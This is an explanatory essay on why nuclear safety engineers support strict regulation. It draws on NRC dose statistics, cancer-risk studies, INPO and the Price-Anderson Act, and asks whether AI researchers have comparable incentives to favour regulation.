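# Why nuclear safety engineers support strict regulation, and whether AI researchers have the same reasons

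## Nuclear safety work, its rules and the comparison with AI

Nuclear safety engineers work out how a reactor could fail and how to prevent the failure or limit its harm. In the United States they work under strict regulation, meaning binding government rules that require proof of safety before a plant may run and are enforced through inspections and penalties. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes contrast these engineers with AI researchers. On this view, nuclear engineers want strict rules because an accident would hurt them first, while AI researchers feel less need for a regulator because they work at desks, in no special danger.

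The argument packs several claims together, and it rests on a picture of engineers standing next to the reactor. Many of them never do.

### Who does what at a nuclear plant

Design engineers, who mostly work for the companies that sell reactors, choose the layout of the core, the cooling systems and the containment building. Some spend less than one working week near used fuel in their entire careers. Safety engineers examine what would happen to the design if a pipe broke, the pumps lost power or somebody misread a gauge. They estimate how likely each chain of failures is and how much radioactive material would escape. Most of this work is calculation, paperwork and argument with colleagues, in an office at the plant or far from it.

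Operators run the reactor from the control room, day and night. Each needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Operators receive little radiation during normal running, but they have to stay during a severe accident.

As part of their ordinary work, maintenance workers open pumps and valves, replace seals and inspect pipes that carry radioactive water. They do most of this during refuelling outages, when the plant shuts down for several weeks and hundreds of contractors arrive. Many of these contractors then travel on to the next plant. The NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* counts 22,509 people whom two or more licence holders monitored for radiation within the year.

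Radiation protection specialists measure the radiation in a room before a crew goes in, then decide how long the crew may stay and what shielding it needs. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) described their method as planning, preparing, carrying out and reviewing each job to keep doses down. It said the specialists were under pressure because managers were streamlining refuelling and maintenance to save money, which tightened schedules and budgets, and because ageing plants made low doses harder to achieve.

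Government inspectors work for the NRC and not for the plant. Some of them, the resident inspectors, keep an office on the site and would share an accident with the staff, though they have no stake in the plant's revenue. (The industry also has inspectors of its own, at a private body called the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO.)

Of all these people, safety engineers think about accidents the most, and they are probably among the least likely to be present when something leaks. This is an inference from where they work, since the NRC's annual tables group reactor workers by reactor type and size of dose, not by job.

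### Dose, limits and the regulator

Americans measure a person's radiation dose in rem, while most other countries use the sievert, which equals 100 rem. Both units reflect the energy that radiation deposits in the body and the damage that type of radiation does. A resident of the United States gets roughly 0.3 rem a year from natural sources such as radon and cosmic rays. For a whole workforce, specialists add up the individual doses and give the total in person-rem. Ten people with 1 rem each, or a hundred with 0.1 rem each, have a total dose of 10 person-rem.

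The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational dose limits for adults* limits adult radiation workers to 5 rem a year, and a contractor's dose at one plant counts against the allowance at the next. Average doses are far lower. According to an NRC table for 2024, reactor owners monitored 122,389 people, and the 52,082 with a measurable dose averaged 0.09 rem. The table shows seven people with between 2 and 3 rem and nobody with more, but it lists travelling workers separately at each employer, so some people's totals for the year were higher than it shows. Industrial radiographers, who use radioactive sources to look for flaws in welds, averaged 0.50 rem, and five of them received 4 rem or more.

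Nobody has managed to measure what a dose of 0.09 rem does to a person. The evidence that radiation causes cancer comes mainly from people who received far more, above all the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A better model?*, rates of some cancers rose in a straight line with the dose among survivors who received more than 0.2 gray (roughly 20 rem). The NRC's *Radiation Exposure and Cancer* reports that public health data do not firmly establish any effect below about 10 rem. The linear no-threshold model extends the straight line down to zero. It assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small, so no level is safe. Under this model, ten person-rem should cause the same expected number of cancers whether ten people share it or a hundred. The NRC accepts the model as a conservative way to estimate risk.

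If every bit of dose carries some risk, staying under 5 rem is not enough. This is the basis for ALARA, the rule that plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. The NRC's *ALARA* defines the rule as making every reasonable effort to keep exposures as far below the limits as is practical, given the state of technology, the cost of an improvement against its benefit to health, and the public interest in using nuclear energy. A manager may therefore decline to spend a million dollars to spare a crew a trivial dose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiation protection programs* makes ALARA a legal duty by requiring each licence holder to use procedures and engineering controls to achieve it. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the NRC proposed dropping this requirement in July 2026.

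In 1954, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, the jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power, on top of its weapons programme. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these roles proved incompatible. The commission nevertheless established the practice of requiring proof of safety before a plant could operate. A utility submitted a safety analysis and, if the commission found it acceptable, received a permit to build. It could load fuel only after the commission had determined that the finished plant met the safety requirements. Reactors were so new that officials had to judge each application individually, with advice from a panel of outside experts. The panel's chairman told a congressional committee in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

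Congress later split the agency, and since 1975 the NRC has handled only the regulatory work. It writes the rules, licenses commercial reactors and their operators, inspects plants, and can fine an owner or order a shutdown. Its authority also covers most civilian uses of radioactive material, including in hospitals. The Department of Energy sets the rules for its own reactors.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

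AI researchers need no licence, and their title is not legally protected. The term includes professors who publish on the theory of machine learning, doctoral students, government scientists who test new models, and engineers who train models at frontier labs. Frontier labs are companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, are a small share of all AI researchers. Some work at frontier labs, others at universities, non-profits and government institutes.

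These people differ in how much money they make from AI and how much they see of unreleased models, so it matters a good deal whom a piece of evidence covers. A survey of authors at academic conferences will include many people who have never worked at a frontier lab. An open letter from lab employees covers only those who were willing to sign, at a few companies.

The usual argument also compares nuclear safety engineers with AI researchers in general. This biases the comparison, because safety engineers have chosen a job whose purpose is to prevent accidents. Their natural counterparts are AI safety researchers, while AI researchers in general are better compared with everyone who designs, builds or runs reactors.

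### How the comparison spread

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology reached a wide public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes how quickly it spread. Within months, leading machine-learning scientists had signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. Only Altman's suggestion concerns how one country regulates its power plants. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities. Dozens of firms build AI models, the same model can be used for legitimate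 chemistry or for making poisons, and AI had not caused mass deaths when they wrote.

Scholars had drawn lessons for AI from nuclear history earlier, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works, at least one of them from 2015. Most of the review concerns nuclear weapons and diplomacy, including the early years of the atomic age, strategy between rival powers, and international agencies and treaties. A relatively new group of works looks instead at safety regulation within a country, using nuclear power and other high-risk sectors such as aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as models.

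The works on domestic regulation would place the burden of proof on AI developers. Wasil and co-authors recommend "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance. Hatz describes this approach as a cornerstone of modern nuclear regulation. Several authors want a single outside body with technical expertise, and suggest the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible templates. Others draw on nuclear liability law, which often holds the plant's operator liable for an accident, caps the liability, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Another suggestion, based on how nuclear plants and airlines report mishaps, is that AI developers should settle in advance which events they will have to report.

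Hatz finds this group of works "quite optimistic" that domestic AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. The works also describe obstacles. Engineers cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does, private companies control the technology, and it is not always clear what "safe" would mean. The works therefore tend to adapt the nuclear model rather than copy it, for example by leaving governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight while a public body runs the tests most critical to safety.

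Hatz answers critics who say the two fields are too different to compare by arguing that finding out a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a useful lesson. That is a fair answer about policies, but it helps less with motives. The works under review are about the institutions that AI needs, and in Hatz's account they come closest to discussing the people inside the industry when they advise building a strong safety culture. A reader could accept all their recommendations without learning whether nuclear engineers like being regulated.

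### Four claims

The argument from danger breaks down into four claims:

1. Nuclear engineers favour strict regulation.
2. They favour it because they are in danger themselves.
3. AI researchers are in less danger from their work.
4. AI researchers therefore have less reason to favour regulation.

Surveys and public statements can help show what nuclear engineers favour, but their reasons are harder to identify. An engineer who faces some danger may also have a professional code to follow, or an employer that would suffer heavy losses from another company's accident. If personal danger explains the support, we would expect contractors who work beside radioactive pipes to ask for stricter rules than designers in offices do. Whether AI researchers are in less danger depends on the type of harm. Radiation injures people who are near it, but some of the disasters that people fear from AI would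 harm everyone, including the researchers. The conclusion also assumes that personal danger is the main reason anyone wants a regulator. If nuclear engineers support strict rules for other reasons, AI researchers may share those reasons, and claim 4 fails even if claim 3 is true.

The word "favour" is also ambiguous. A person can want a rule, campaign for it, or work safely without one, and evidence that someone does one of these is weak evidence that they do the others. An operator who follows every procedure may think many of them are pointless. A designer may tell a pollster that strong regulation is good but never write to a member of Congress. A researcher at a frontier lab who tests models for dangerous behaviour may want binding rules, or may believe that careful testing makes them unnecessary.

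Radiation doses show how easily the three can be confused. The average collective dose per reactor was 753 person-rem in 1983, according to an old NRC report, and 53 person-rem in 2024. The older counting method may have overstated doses by about 10 percent, which is far too little to explain the drop. Plants clearly became much better at protecting their workers, but they had a legal duty to do so, and doses would have fallen just as much whether workers liked ALARA or resented it.

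## The view that personal danger makes engineers favour strict rules

Hyman Rickover, the admiral who led the development of the US Navy's nuclear-powered ships, said his fundamental rule was to make everything safe enough that he would gladly let his own son operate it. *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026) retells the remark and credits Rickover's perfectionism for the fleet's record of more than 179 million miles without a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed human health or the environment. Williams writes in tribute and as an insider, being a former submarine officer who heads the federal agency that now supports the naval reactor programme.

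The idea behind the remark is that people take the most care with a machine when they, or someone they love, will have to be near it. Submarine crews are the clearest case, because they sleep a short walk from the reactor for weeks or months at a time and cannot leave if something goes wrong.

Nuclear staff on land have died in accidents too. On 3 January 1961, three servicemen were reassembling the control rod drives of SL-1, a small Army reactor at what is now Idaho National Laboratory. One of them lifted the central rod much too far, the power surged within milliseconds, and all three died. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the explosion of 26 April 1986 killed two workers. Another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation sickness, and 28 of them, including six firefighters, died within four months. On 30 September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan,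 poured too much enriched uranium solution into a tank, which started a nuclear chain reaction beside them. Two of the three men in the crew died over the following months.

No member of the public developed acute radiation sickness in any of these accidents. People further away may have died of cancer years later, especially after Chernobyl, but everyone who died quickly was at the site. In that sense, the usual argument is right that an accident hurts the staff first.

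### Sharing the risk

Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, turn the same intuition into a moral rule that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to bear some of the harm. They admire the code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian king, under which a builder died if his house collapsed and killed its owner. A builder knows more about the foundations than the client does, can save money on them, and can probably fool an inspector. By the same reasoning, people who repair helicopters should be ready to go on flights chosen at random.

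Their argument is strongest for rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant manager can save $1 million a year by skipping maintenance, and that this adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $5 billion. The expected loss is $5 million a year, five times the saving. But a manager who keeps a tenth of the saving as a bonus collects $100,000 a year and has a 97 percent chance of going thirty years without the accident. Nobody outside the plant could tell from its record that anything was wrong. If the manager had to share the loss, the temptation to skip maintenance would shrink or disappear.

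Taleb and Sandis also think that exposure to danger filters out reckless people, as when bad drivers' own crashes take them off the road. This argument fits nuclear power poorly, because severe reactor accidents are so rare that a careless engineer will probably retire without causing one, and the victims may be night-shift workers who had no part in the mistake.

A larger difficulty is that Taleb and Sandis offer their rule as one that works without the state, because customers refuse to deal with a seller who does not share the risk. If engineers would willingly fly in the helicopter, perhaps nobody needs to inspect it. Similarly, Rickover was describing a standard he set for his own programme, and Navy reactors do not need a licence from the NRC. His evidence to Congress after Three Mile Island, *1979 Rickover Testimony (5/24/1979) on Safety Philosophy* (Rickover, 1979), was mostly about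 how the Navy trained its operators. Danger may well make people careful, but that alone does not show that it makes them want binding government rules.

### Why a careful worker still wants a rule

It is fairly easy to explain why personal danger would lead people who handle radioactive equipment to favour strict rules. They can work quickly, keep their distance and watch their dosimeters, but much of their dose depends on the employer, who buys the shielding, sets the schedule and decides how many people will share a job.

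Allen (2025), in *Annual Compliance Report on Radiation Protection*, describes precautions at Point Lepreau, a one-reactor plant in eastern Canada. Before work in the boiler cabinets, the plant added shielding to the platforms below, where crews wait their turn. It also scheduled a pipe-fitting job for about three and a half months after the 2025 shutdown, to give radioactive material time to decay. Workers themselves proposed that the fuelling machine push a radioactive inspection head out onto a trough, so that nobody had to reach in and pull it out with a long-handled tool. But no worker alone could have bought the shielding or delayed the pipe job.

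Asking for protection can also put a contractor's future work at risk. Every extra day of a refuelling outage costs the owner money, and a contractor who keeps requesting more lead shielding may not be hired for the next one, because others will take the job without the extra shielding. A binding rule removes this competition by requiring the same protection for every contractor.

Bradley Clawson's career shows how a worker can use such a rule. According to Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers*, Clawson spent more than three decades handling highly radioactive material at Idaho National Laboratory, often in "hot cells", heavily contaminated rooms with thick concrete walls. A member of the United Steelworkers union, he cited safety standards when he argued for respirators and more shielding. The Department of Energy, which runs the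 laboratory, had no ALARA rule when he started and adopted one in 1993. Clawson conceded that the rule could slow planning, because a person's dose in a hot cell can change with where they stand, but said, "In the long run it helped us as workers."

Workers have a stronger basis for requesting protection under ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") than under a fixed limit. A worker whose dose is far below 5 rem a year cannot complain that the employer is breaking the limit, but under ALARA can still ask for a lead blanket, and the employer has to explain why providing one would be unreasonable.

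Clawson objects to the government's current plans to loosen these standards. "The people not doing the job are the ones calculating the risk," he told the reporter, and his union called the changes a "dangerous rewriting of radiation safety rules". A 2025 report from the Idaho laboratory concluded that dropping ALARA would save money and still protect workers. If personal danger makes people favour strict rules, we would expect the workers who receive the dose to defend the rule and the institution that pays for the precautions to be more willing to drop it. But Clawson is one retired fuel handler, and his account doesn't show what the laboratory's engineers wanted. Unions also have other reasons to defend such rules, which can give them more bargaining power.

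### A model of self-interest

The danger view becomes easier to test when we write it down as a calculation. Suppose a rule would cut a worker's own chance of death by *d*. Let *L* be the money value put on that life, and *c* what the rule costs the worker personally in pay, time or annoyance. A purely self-interested worker favours the rule if

*d* × *L* > *c*

The value *L* comes from small risks. If someone wants an extra $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, *L* is $10 million.

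A rule might spare a worker 10 rem over a career. A common estimate is roughly 0.0005 cancer deaths per rem, so *d* is 0.005, or 1 in 200. With *L* at $10 million, the rule is worth about $50,000 to the worker, or $5,000 per rem avoided.

When the NRC (2022) weighs the costs and benefits of its decisions, it similarly multiplies the value of a life by the risk of death from radiation. It uses $9.0 million per life, in 2014 dollars, and an Environmental Protection Agency estimate of 0.00058 cancer deaths per rem, which gives $5,200 per person-rem. Its 1995 figure was lower, at $2,000, mainly because it then valued a life at $3 million. The $5,200 is close to the worker's $5,000 because both calculations start from nearly the same numbers, so the match does not show that real workers value their safety at this rate.

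The NRC counts costs to the plant's owner that a self-interested worker would ignore. Suppose some shielding would cost the owner $100,000 and spare a crew 5 person-rem in total. At $5,200 per person-rem, the benefit is $26,000, so the shielding fails the NRC's test. The crew would still want the shielding because they pay none of the $100,000. A self-interested worker should therefore want stricter rules than a cost-benefit analysis supports, as long as somebody else pays.

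A stricter dose limit can sometimes cost a worker money. Suppose a travelling contractor is close to the annual limit when a lower one is proposed. The lower limit would spare the contractor half a rem, valued at $2,500, but would also rule out a four-week job paying $3,000 a week, leaving the contractor $9,500 worse off. The people with the highest doses may therefore be the keenest on shielding and the most opposed to a lower limit. Asking them whether they support "strict regulation" would not reveal this difference.

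Favouring a rule is also much cheaper than fighting for one. Let *q* be the chance that a person's campaigning decides the matter, and *a* what the campaigning costs that person. The person campaigns only if

*q* × (*d* × *L* − *c*) > *a*

In a hot cell, *q*, the chance that one person's effort decides the outcome, can be large. Suppose a lead blanket would spare a worker 0.2 rem, which is worth $1,000 to them, and the supervisor agrees to half of such requests. Ten minutes of arguing then has an expected value of $500. The same worker has much less reason to push for a national rule worth $50,000 to them. If one letter to the NRC has a 1-in-100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, writing it has an expected value of 50 cents.

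Unions make campaigning easier to justify by pooling their members' stakes. If a thousand members each stand to gain $50,000, they have $50 million at stake together, so even a 1-in-1,000 chance of success would justify spending $50,000 on lawyers and experts. The model fits Clawson's story, since he argued for shielding at work, where he could win, and his union led the public protest. It also suggests that workers without a union could be in real danger and want a stricter rule, yet never say so in public. The model's two conditions apply to any occupation, including AI research, but the numbers can be very different.

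### How dangerous the doses are

*Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) gives a more direct estimate of the risk per rem than the official one used in the example above. It reports on INWORKS, a project that followed 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, some from as early as 1944. The researchers combined the workers' dosimeter and death records, and compared people of the same country, age, sex, birth period and social class who had received different doses. Of the 103,553 workers who had died, 28,089 died of solid cancers, meaning all cancers except those of the blood and lymph system.

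The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray of accumulated dose. The margin of error was wide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 27 to 77 percent. In the researchers' model,

cancer death rate = baseline rate × (1 + 0.52 × dose in gray)

Mother Jones reported this as a 50 percent increase in deaths from certain cancers among workers with low doses, but left out "per gray", which changes the meaning. For most of the radiation these workers received, a gray is about 100 rem. At the current average measurable dose of 0.09 rem a year, a US reactor worker would take about 1,100 years to accumulate one gray.

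The INWORKS workers with any recorded dose had accumulated 0.0209 gray on average, or roughly 2 rem. Multiplying 0.52 by 0.0209 gives an increase of about 1.1 percent in the death rate from solid cancer. About 27 percent of the deaths in the study were from solid cancer, so the average dose would raise a worker's chance of dying that way by about 0.3 percentage points. Among 1,000 such workers, that means around 274 deaths from solid cancer instead of 271. (This is only approximate, partly because some of the extra cancer deaths would replace deaths from other causes.)

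The risk could be higher. When Richardson and colleagues looked only at doses below 0.1 gray, the estimated increase roughly doubled to 112 percent per gray, which would mean about six extra deaths per 1,000 workers at the average dose. Below 0.02 gray, the data are too limited to show whether radiation raises the risk, and the confidence interval ranges from a protective effect to an increase of about 400 percent per gray.

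The researchers had no records of who smoked, but smoking does not seem to explain the result. The estimate fell only slightly, to 46 percent, when they excluded lung cancer. Nor did they find a clear link between radiation and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking often causes. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission points out in *INWORKS* that the study left out doses from material that workers inhaled or swallowed, so it may overstate the risk. The regulator considers the result comparable to the estimates from atomic bomb survivors and sees no need for immediate action.

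In the model's terms, three extra deaths per 1,000 workers at 2 rem is about 0.0014 deaths per rem, nearly three times the figure in the example. A worker who accepted the INWORKS estimate would value the 10-rem rule at about $140,000 instead of $50,000. This makes the danger view more plausible for anyone who would avoid 10 rem, but few people at a modern reactor would.

### Who receives the dose

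According to the NRC, 57 percent of the people whom US reactor owners monitored in 2024 had no measurable dose, and another 31 percent received less than 0.1 rem. About 1 percent received 0.5 rem or more. Boiling-water reactors, which send slightly radioactive steam through their turbines, averaged 95 person-rem each, compared with 32 for pressurised-water reactors, which keep the reactor water in a separate loop.

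Unlike these records, Canada's separate engineers from pipefitters. The *2005 Report on Occupational Radiation Exposures in Canada* (Sont, 2006) breaks down reactor workers' doses by job. The table below gives preliminary figures for 2004, converted to rem. The last column uses the example's $5,000 per rem to show what a worker would gain in a year if a rule removed the whole dose.

| Job at Canadian reactors, 2004 | Workers | Share with no recorded dose | Average dose (rem) | Value of avoiding all of it |
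|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and radiation control | 568 | 29% | 0.210 | $1,050 |
| Fuel handling | 113 | 25% | 0.198 | $990 |
| Mechanical maintenance | 1,451 | 35% | 0.156 | $780 |
| Operations | 2,318 | 41% | 0.102 | $510 |
| Electrical maintenance | 1,390 | 49% | 0.067 | $335 |
| Scientific and professional | 2,504 | 72% | 0.042 | $210 |
| Administration | 3,948 | 86% | 0.015 | $75 |

Engineers most likely fall under "scientific and professional", together with other technical staff. The group's average dose was about a quarter of a mechanic's, and nearly three-quarters of its members had no recorded dose. Some do work near radiation, since 61 of the 2,504 received between 0.5 and 2 rem. But for the average member, even a perfect rule would be worth only $210 a year, or around $600 with the higher risk estimate from INWORKS. It would not take many hours of extra paperwork to cancel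 that benefit.

These figures are old and come from a single country with its own type of reactor. Doses have probably fallen since. CNSC's *Protecting workers* gives an average of 0.065 rem for the Canadian nuclear sector in 2017, compared with Sont's 0.085 rem for reactor workers in 2003. More recent records also show that manual workers receive the highest doses. At Point Lepreau in 2024, a fuel handler received the highest individual dose, 1.14 rem. CNIC, a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, reports in *Exposure of workers at nuclear reactor facilities for power generation (FY2022)* (2023) that subcontractors averaged 0.07 rem and received 96 percent of the total dose, while the power companies' own staff averaged 0.01 rem.

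Design and safety engineers who work in offices away from the plant barely appear in tables of workers' radiation doses, although safety engineers at a plant receive some radiation during walk-through inspections.

The danger has also shrunk over time. The NRC's *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors, 1980* gives an average of 0.7 rem for US reactor workers with a measurable dose that year, and about 1 rem for contractors who moved between plants. The average for reactor workers was almost eight times the 2024 figure. At $5,000 per rem, the harm from the average worker's annual dose fell from $3,500 to $450. If personal danger is the main reason for supporting strict rules, support should have been much stronger in 1980 than it is now, and industrial radiographers, whose doses are several times those of reactor workers, should be among the strongest supporters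 today.

### The danger of an accident

The popular argument is about accidents, which routine doses leave out. The world's power reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, or 10 million worker-years if each had 500 people on site. If all 30 early deaths at Chernobyl are counted as staff, a worker's chance of being killed soon after an accident was roughly 3 in a million per year. At $10 million per life, removing that risk would be worth $30 a year to the average worker, much less than removing the routine dose.

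This number is uncertain because nearly the whole estimate rests on one accident, and Taleb and Sandis warn against trusting the record when rare events do most of the harm. The reactors also ran under some regulation, so the record is weak evidence of how many people would have died without it. A control-room operator, who has to stay at the plant in an emergency, faces more risk than the average employee. But even if the true risk were ten times higher, the stake would be $300 a year.

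Workers may not reason this way. A vivid accident can frighten people more than a small yearly dose, though people who work beside a hazard every day sometimes play it down. The Department of Energy's *2024 Summary* reports that one person at the department's sites exceeded 2 rem in five years. That person received 3 rem at Los Alamos in 2020, when a protective glove failed and radioactive material escaped. An accident like that may affect how nearby colleagues see their own risk more than the average dose does.

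This argument is harder to extend to engineers who work in offices. Accidents have mostly killed people operating equipment or fighting fires, while Chernobyl's reactor designers worked in Moscow. The danger may still feel close to an engineer who once operated reactors, or who has friends on the maintenance crew or family living near the plant. But that engineer worries mainly about other people, as Rickover did when he spoke of his son, and *d*, the cut in the engineer's own chance of death, matters little.

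## The view that shared liability makes the industry favour strict rules

A nuclear company can lose far more from an accident than an engineer in an office can, even when the accident happens at another company's plant. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* uses this to explain why American plants became safer after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Rees argues that the companies realised the worst operator among them could put them all out of business, so each had a stake in how the others ran their plants. He calls the system they built "communitarian regulation". It relies on "industrial morality", meaning shared standards of responsible operation, and on "communal pressure" against companies that fall short.

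### What Three Mile Island cost the other companies

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at one of the plant's two reactors and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report written for the NRC to send to Congress, the accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The clean-up took about 12 years and cost $973 million.

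Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had suffered nearly the same failure 18 months earlier. Jack Devanney, a critic of the NRC, says the shift supervisor there went against his training, worked out what was happening and prevented any damage. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania, who could have stopped the leak by isolating the valve.

The accident harmed other companies mainly by reducing their future business. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, attributes to it 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a licence for a new project. Wallace, a former utility executive, probably attributes too much to the accident, because utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity began to grow more slowly and construction costs rose. But the accident also led the NRC to tighten its rules, which made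 plants still more expensive to build. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010.

### How INPO works

The utilities founded INPO, their own inspection body, later in 1979. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended it, but no law required it. Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs.

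Companies help write INPO's standards, but INPO makes the final decisions. The standards describe excellent practice, which is more than the law requires. INPO follows each plant's operating data and periodically sends a team to inspect the plant. The team includes people from other companies' plants, who know from experience where problems are easily missed. Its report is confidential, so competitors and journalists don't see it.

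INPO rates each plant and briefs its managers and the company's chief executive together. Chief executives must also attend a closed meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants explain to their peers what went wrong and how they will fix it. Morris said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal units.

If a plant still doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Wallace lists changes of leadership among the results and says that INPO's pressure can lead to a shutdown. The rating also affects what insurers charge and how much they will cover. Devanney thinks a US plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to buy insurance, which makes voluntary membership close to compulsory. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until senior executives reviewed it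 and gave it more authority.

INPO also has close ties to the government. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), endorses some of INPO's programmes and relies on it to oversee the training of operating and maintenance staff. The NRC also wrote its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) with INPO, although INPO belongs to the companies that the NRC regulates.

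Plants improved greatly under this system. By Wallace's figures, a typical plant in the 1980s produced 63 percent of its maximum possible output and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2011, it produced 91 percent and typically had none. Radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because over the same years the NRC became stricter and companies gained experience. Devanney, who admires INPO's inspectors, attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to demand catching up with an oversupply of power plants.

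In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) tried to isolate INPO's contribution with a computer simulation. Khan modelled how information about problems travels through the industry via INPO, then connected this model to an existing model of a single utility so that the simulated plant could learn from other plants' experience. According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, the results showed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The simulation supports the idea that shared lessons can make a plant more reliable, but its results depend on how much learning the model assumes, so they cannot show how much INPO has helped real plants.

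The finding also suggests a simpler reason to join INPO. Jeff Place, an INPO vice-president, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. At that price, a plant with seven such shutdowns a year would lose about $70 million. A company might therefore welcome INPO's inspectors even if another company's accident could never hurt it.

### How the shared premium works

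The Price-Anderson Act makes the owners share liability in a more literal sense. Congress passed it in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. The law capped what the companies could owe the public and set up a way to pay victims.

Money for victims now comes in two layers. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors pay a "retrospective premium" to cover the rest, split equally among the reactors wherever the accident happened. The current regulation, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), limits this premium to $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident and $24,714,000 in any one year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists 95 reactors in the pool, the 94 in operation and a closed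 one in California.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors on the other side of the country would owe $1 billion, spread over five years because of the annual limit. The owner of the damaged reactor would owe the same $100 million for it, but would also have lost a reactor and have a site to clean up.

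The owners' shared liability is capped. An owner can owe at most $165.9 million per reactor, including a possible 5 percent surcharge, and the two layers together provide about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates of the off-site economic damage from their worst imaginable accidents. The estimates ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. At the upper end, about $40 billion would be uncovered, and Congress would have to decide who paid it. Critics of the Act call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents.

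### Money or reputation

Devanney calls the Act a "suicide pact" and thinks that Three Mile Island made the owners notice they were insuring one another. The dates and amounts make this an unlikely main explanation. Congress created the shared premium in 1975, when it was only $5 million per reactor, and the owners did not found INPO until four years later, after the accident. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island over the years. That was well within the first layer of insurance, so the accident did not trigger the shared premium and the other owners paid nothing under the Act.

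The premium is now more than 30 times larger, but its expected cost is still small. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate a 5 percent chance of an accident that damages a reactor core over ten years, apparently for all US reactors together, or about 0.5 percent a year. If every such accident triggered the full $158 million, the expected cost would be $790,000 per reactor per year. But Three Mile Island, which damaged a core, cost the other owners nothing in premiums. If one core accident in ten triggered the full amount, the expected cost would be $79,000 per reactor per year, less than a hundredth of the cost of one simple emergency shutdown.

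Owners could lose much more if a frightened government closed every reactor after an accident. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour brings in about $315 million a year. A six-month closure would cost its owner about $158 million in sales, the same as the maximum premium, but over six months instead of seven years. A permanent closure would cost far more.

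This has happened, though not in the United States. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors and has now done so. Camacho adds that Fukushima halted an expected revival of nuclear construction in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) instead says that falling natural gas prices and uncertainty about carbon rules put most of the planned American reactors on hold. It also reports that 13 US reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, seven because they could not compete on price, three because they needed expensive repairs, and three under agreements with state regulators.

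American companies may therefore overestimate how much a distant accident would cost them, but that belief can still affect how they behave. INPO's founders had just seen an accident at one plant turn the public and the regulator against the whole industry, and this damage to the industry's reputation explains the timing of INPO's founding better than the premium does.

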